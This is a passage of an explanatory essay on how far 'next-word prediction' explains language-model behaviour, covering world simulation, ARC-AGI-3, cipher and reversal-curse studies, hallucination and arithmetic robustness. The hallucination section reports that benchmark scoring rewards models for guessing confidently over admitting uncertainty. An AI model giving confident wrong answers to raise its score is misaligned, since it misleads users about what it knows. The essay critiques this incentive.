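| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching favours the trained model, which was trained on thousands of replies in the right wording. Claude may sometimes have predicted the correct event in different words, so the gap overstates the difference in how well the two models predict events in the environments. The trained model also received a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld.

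In a more demanding test, agents completed tasks inside the predicted world, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. In WebShop the figure was 67%, largely because the model could not predict the shop's actual search results. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

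The predictions were also useful. In WebShop, an agent could ask the model what would happen before committing to a purchase. With up to two such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, though GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%, and more checks did not reliably help.

Li and colleagues describe this as a move from next-token to next-state prediction, but they used supervised training to make the models predict the environment's replies one token at a time. The training text was different because it now recorded the results of actions. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce a usable simulator of a simple world. The researchers did not look inside the models, so the study doesn't show whether the models keep one consistent record of the drawers and their contents or rely on many local rules, as Othello-GPT may do.

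### Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar environment

Those models learned their environments from thousands of examples. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, revised in April, gives the best AI score at release as 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

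*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes observations from the test to the model and sends the model's actions back. It can also manage how much of the earlier play remains in the model's input. This could matter a great deal in a long game, because a model that loses its record of what it has tried may have to rediscover the same rule.

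The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses its 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses therefore shows how much the result can depend on the software around the model, rather than progress over time.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat or recombine familiar text. Even a score of 62.7% requires a system to learn from the results of its own actions in environments whose rules it wasn't given. But the scores don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, reward training or practice on similar games. The foundation also says it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

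### What still happens one token at a time

When a standard chat model answers a question, calls a search engine or makes a move in a game, it still produces text one token at a time. Reward training changes the token probabilities but not this procedure.

Training by reward changes what the probabilities mean. When a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 in the Great Wall example, that is a forecast of what people have written, and anyone can check it against the web pages. When the reward-trained model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.24, that is how often it will give this answer if the program draws tokens at random. This figure doesn't have to match how often "Yes" appears in the web pages for the model to work as intended, so the word "predictor" fits the base model better. Many of the tokens in an agent's record also come from search results, program output or the state of a game,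 which the model has read but did not write.

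## Where next-word prediction still explains behaviour

"Next-word predictor" describes a base model well and helps explain how such a model responds to an instruction. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, it gave an example in which the older GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. On the web, an instruction often appears in a list of exercises or essay topics, so another instruction is a reasonable prediction of what comes next.

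People who use base models therefore write a text whose likely continuation is the answer they want, for instance by putting "Question:" before the request and "Answer:" after it. Base models in 2026 still have the same training objective, although newer ones were probably pretrained on more chat transcripts and so may answer more often. In chat models, post-training hides much of this behaviour. To find what remains, researchers look for tasks where the right answer differs from what a good predictor of web text would output.

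### Common and rare ciphers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) identifies such tasks by reasoning from the training objective. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper predicts that models will do better when a task is common in web text and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

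One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". People use this shift in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. The researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift to undo, gave them an example, and had them decode 100 ordinary sentences for each shift.

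When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it got less than 3% right, including 2% with a shift of 2. Anyone who decodes by counting through the alphabet should find a shift of 2 about as easy as 1 or 3, so GPT-4 seems to have learned particular ciphers instead of the general procedure. The frequency of each shift in web text does not fully explain the results, because a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the text that the researchers checked, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

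The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of tasks.

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | The same with an invented ending | 13% |

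Sorting numbers provides a control. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending sorts and 80% on descending ones, so reverse order is not always hard for the model.

The probability of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

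p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is as text. Suppose the message decodes to "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" A model that is slightly unsure of the cipher might give this sentence a fit of 0.9 and give "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" a fit of 0.01. If the second sentence is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary text, the model will favour it by about 11 to 1. A model that knew the cipher perfectly would give the second sentence a fit of zero and reject it, however common it was. The researchers claim only that a good predictor should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors, not that models actually do so.

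GPT-4 often makes mistakes like decoding one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The wrong sentence is fluent, has the right number of words and starts with the right letter.

Models do worse on rare tasks because web text contains fewer examples of them. Almost any learner does better with more practice, so a network trained on the same text with another objective might well show the same effect. The preference for likely answers has more to do with the next-word objective. People also read a misprinted sentence as the one they expected, and most of us are slow to recite the alphabet backwards. But someone with pencil and paper who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, while a language model may fail at the second.

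McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for models, not impossible. They used simple prompts and chose tasks where they expected errors, so their scores do not show how often these errors occur in everyday use.

### After training for reasoning

A year later, many of the same researchers tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. For example, o1 scored 100% at joining the first letters of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters.

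The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It decoded ordinary sentences about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, but it did worse on 12 when the sentences were less likely. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely ones. It also tended to write more reasoning before it gave an unlikely answer, which suggests that these cases were harder for it even when it got them right.

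Later work mostly concerns smaller or older models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method in which a model writes its own instructions for a task, which helped most with uncommon shifts. The paper suggests that the instructions reminded models to wrap around from "z" to "a". If so, the models could carry out the procedure but did not reliably do so without the reminder. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and examined which shift each model inferred had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any particular shift, but each model clearly favoured some over others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that models are less accurate even at copying a pattern from their prompt when its tokens are rare.

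*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives a reason to expect these effects to shrink. Researchers added two artificial tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and varied how often the tasks appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger still, and they can decode any shift cipher by running a few lines of code. They probably do much better on the 2023 tests, but o1's results suggest that an effect could be missing on an easy test and still appear on harder items.

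### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always with the name and description in the same order.

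When the training sentences gave the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. The model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had seen other facts in both orders.

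The training loss offers an explanation. For the text "A is B", leaving out the word "is", it is

loss = −ln p(A) − ln p(B | A)

Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but the next-word loss does not reward the network for predicting A after B. A system that reasoned about its own probabilities could use Bayes' rule to derive one from the other. The network instead computes p(A | B) by running on a text that begins with B, and training on "A is B" does not necessarily change its output for that text.

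Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing the training objective. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3 4B scored near 0% on reversed facts. Before each full sentence, the researchers then added a copy with some words hidden, so that the model sometimes had to predict A after seeing B. A related version of Gemma trained this way scored 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. When the researchers never hid A, accuracy fell to 0%. This is unusually direct evidence that a failure comes from what the model was trained to predict. The model trained with hidden words seemed to store the reversed fact as a separate entry instead of linking the two directions, although the researchers looked only for simple, linear links.

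The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "A is B" in a user's message can answer questions from B to A, so it does not lack the logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that models understood inverse relations, and that training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got a similar benefit by also training on reversed text with names left intact. They point out that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem, because most facts are mentioned only rarely. Some statements, however, can't validly be reversed. "Every dog is a mammal" does not imply that every mammal is a dog, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026)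 warns that careless tests may give models credit for invalid reversals.

With real facts, the failure is only partial. Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. If anything, this understates the gap, because they asked the reverse question only about parents GPT-4 had already named correctly. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models in that study did worse in reverse, and letting models think before answering narrowed the gap.

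The same study found that models could recognize the correct answer to a reverse question as easily as to a direct one, and concluded that they have the association but have trouble recalling it. However, a model shown "Tom Cruise" as a possible son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer can start from his name and recall his mother, which is the direction it has learned. Recognizing the answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored in both directions.

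People also find it harder to recall a memorized list backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human result as stark as theirs, in which learning a fact in one order gave the models no advantage in the other.

### A parking ticket from a brake

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models give impossible events a lower probability than merely improbable ones, using 154 sets of sentences in English and 57 in Mandarin. In one English set, a car is given a parking ticket by an explorer, which is improbable, or by a brake, which is impossible. A model was correct if it gave the whole sentence ending in "explorer" a higher probability than the one ending in "brake".

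The 35 models did well when the possible event was also typical and the impossible word was unrelated to the topic. In the hardest comparison, where the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible one did not, as with "brake" and "explorer", all the models performed at or below chance. During training, the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) generally improved on the other English comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

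This probably happens because words related to the topic are usually good predictions, so training rewards a model for favouring them. Such a model may still be good at predicting what people write. People write almost nothing about tickets from either brakes or explorers, so training does little to make it rank the two correctly. This is a good argument against treating a sentence's probability as the model's estimate of how likely the event is.

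People show some of the same effect. In an earlier experiment that Michaelov and colleagues discuss, readers learned that someone at an art museum had waited "in a long", and were more prepared for the next word to be "painting" than "toothbrush", though both are impossible. But when people judge whether a sentence makes sense, they rate the impossible events as less plausible. Michaelov and colleagues compared probabilities in base models and did not ask chat models for such a judgement, so their results do not show that a 2026 chat model would say a brake can issue tickets. They also tested only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living thing can do.

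### Why a guess can sound like knowledge

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue that some confident false answers follow from the statistics of pretraining. For example, the birthday of someone rarely mentioned in the training text can't be inferred from other facts, so a model that doesn't know it can do no better than spread its probability over the year. After "Her birthday is", the text should continue with a date, and a date drawn at random will be wrong about 364 times in 365. The sentence sounds equally confident whether the date is right or wrong, because people who write down birthdays usually know them.

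The researchers prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts of this kind. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often things actually occur in the text. It applies to any system that learns to imitate the distribution of text in this way, not only to next-word predictors. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but it would then imitate its training text less closely.

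Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring tests discourages it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing never lowers the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

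OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Developers can therefore greatly reduce confident errors without adding knowledge, though the GPT-5 model, released in 2025, still made many. Scoring that rewards guessing has the same effect on students in exams.

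### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that developers long used to measure reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. If a model reasons its way to the answer, these changes should hardly matter. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. But the strongest model families lost little, and GPT-4o's average barely changed.

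Part of the drop may be contamination, since the original problems were public. Models may also add by heuristics that work better for some numbers than for others. Chance may also explain some of the drop. A model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about 3 percentage points from one set of 100 questions to another, so scores from 84% to 96% would not be surprising. Ivanova and colleagues made this point in a 2025 reanalysis, and added that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. More generally, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) notes that when scores fall on a new benchmark, the test may be harder, or contamination may have inflated the old scores.

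Accuracy fell much further when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, which is too much to be explained by chance.

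A predictor would plausibly learn this habit, since school problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need. Pupils learn it too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most combined the two numbers to get an answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their own problems to people, so we don't know how much worse the models were than people. A reader could also reasonably suspect that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason.

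The newest model in the study dates from September 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about models two years later. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had a related weakness. They often did the calculations even when a request made no sense, such as one about refuelling an electric car.

### Letters that a model does not see

In 2024, many chat models said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. This error has more to do with tokens than with next-word prediction, though people often cite it as proof that the models only predict words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model does not receive the individual letters. A model that read single characters could have the same training objective without this handicap.

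Models learn spelling indirectly. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. But models have trouble counting letters without writing them out. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave 2 or 3 as the number of D's in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, reliably got it right by first spelling the word, which put the letters in the text as separate tokens it could count. People also overlook letters in familiar units. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that readers searching a page for a particular letter often miss it in very common words such as "the".

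Tokens alone cannot explain why GPT-4 could undo a cipher with a shift of 3 but not one with a shift of 2, since both require it to read and write individual letters. A single task can involve both kinds of error. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count a string of 30 letters, it correctly answered 30. When they gave it 29 letters, it also answered 30, which is much more common in text. Tokens may have made the letters harder to count, but they do not explain why GPT-4 gave the more common number.
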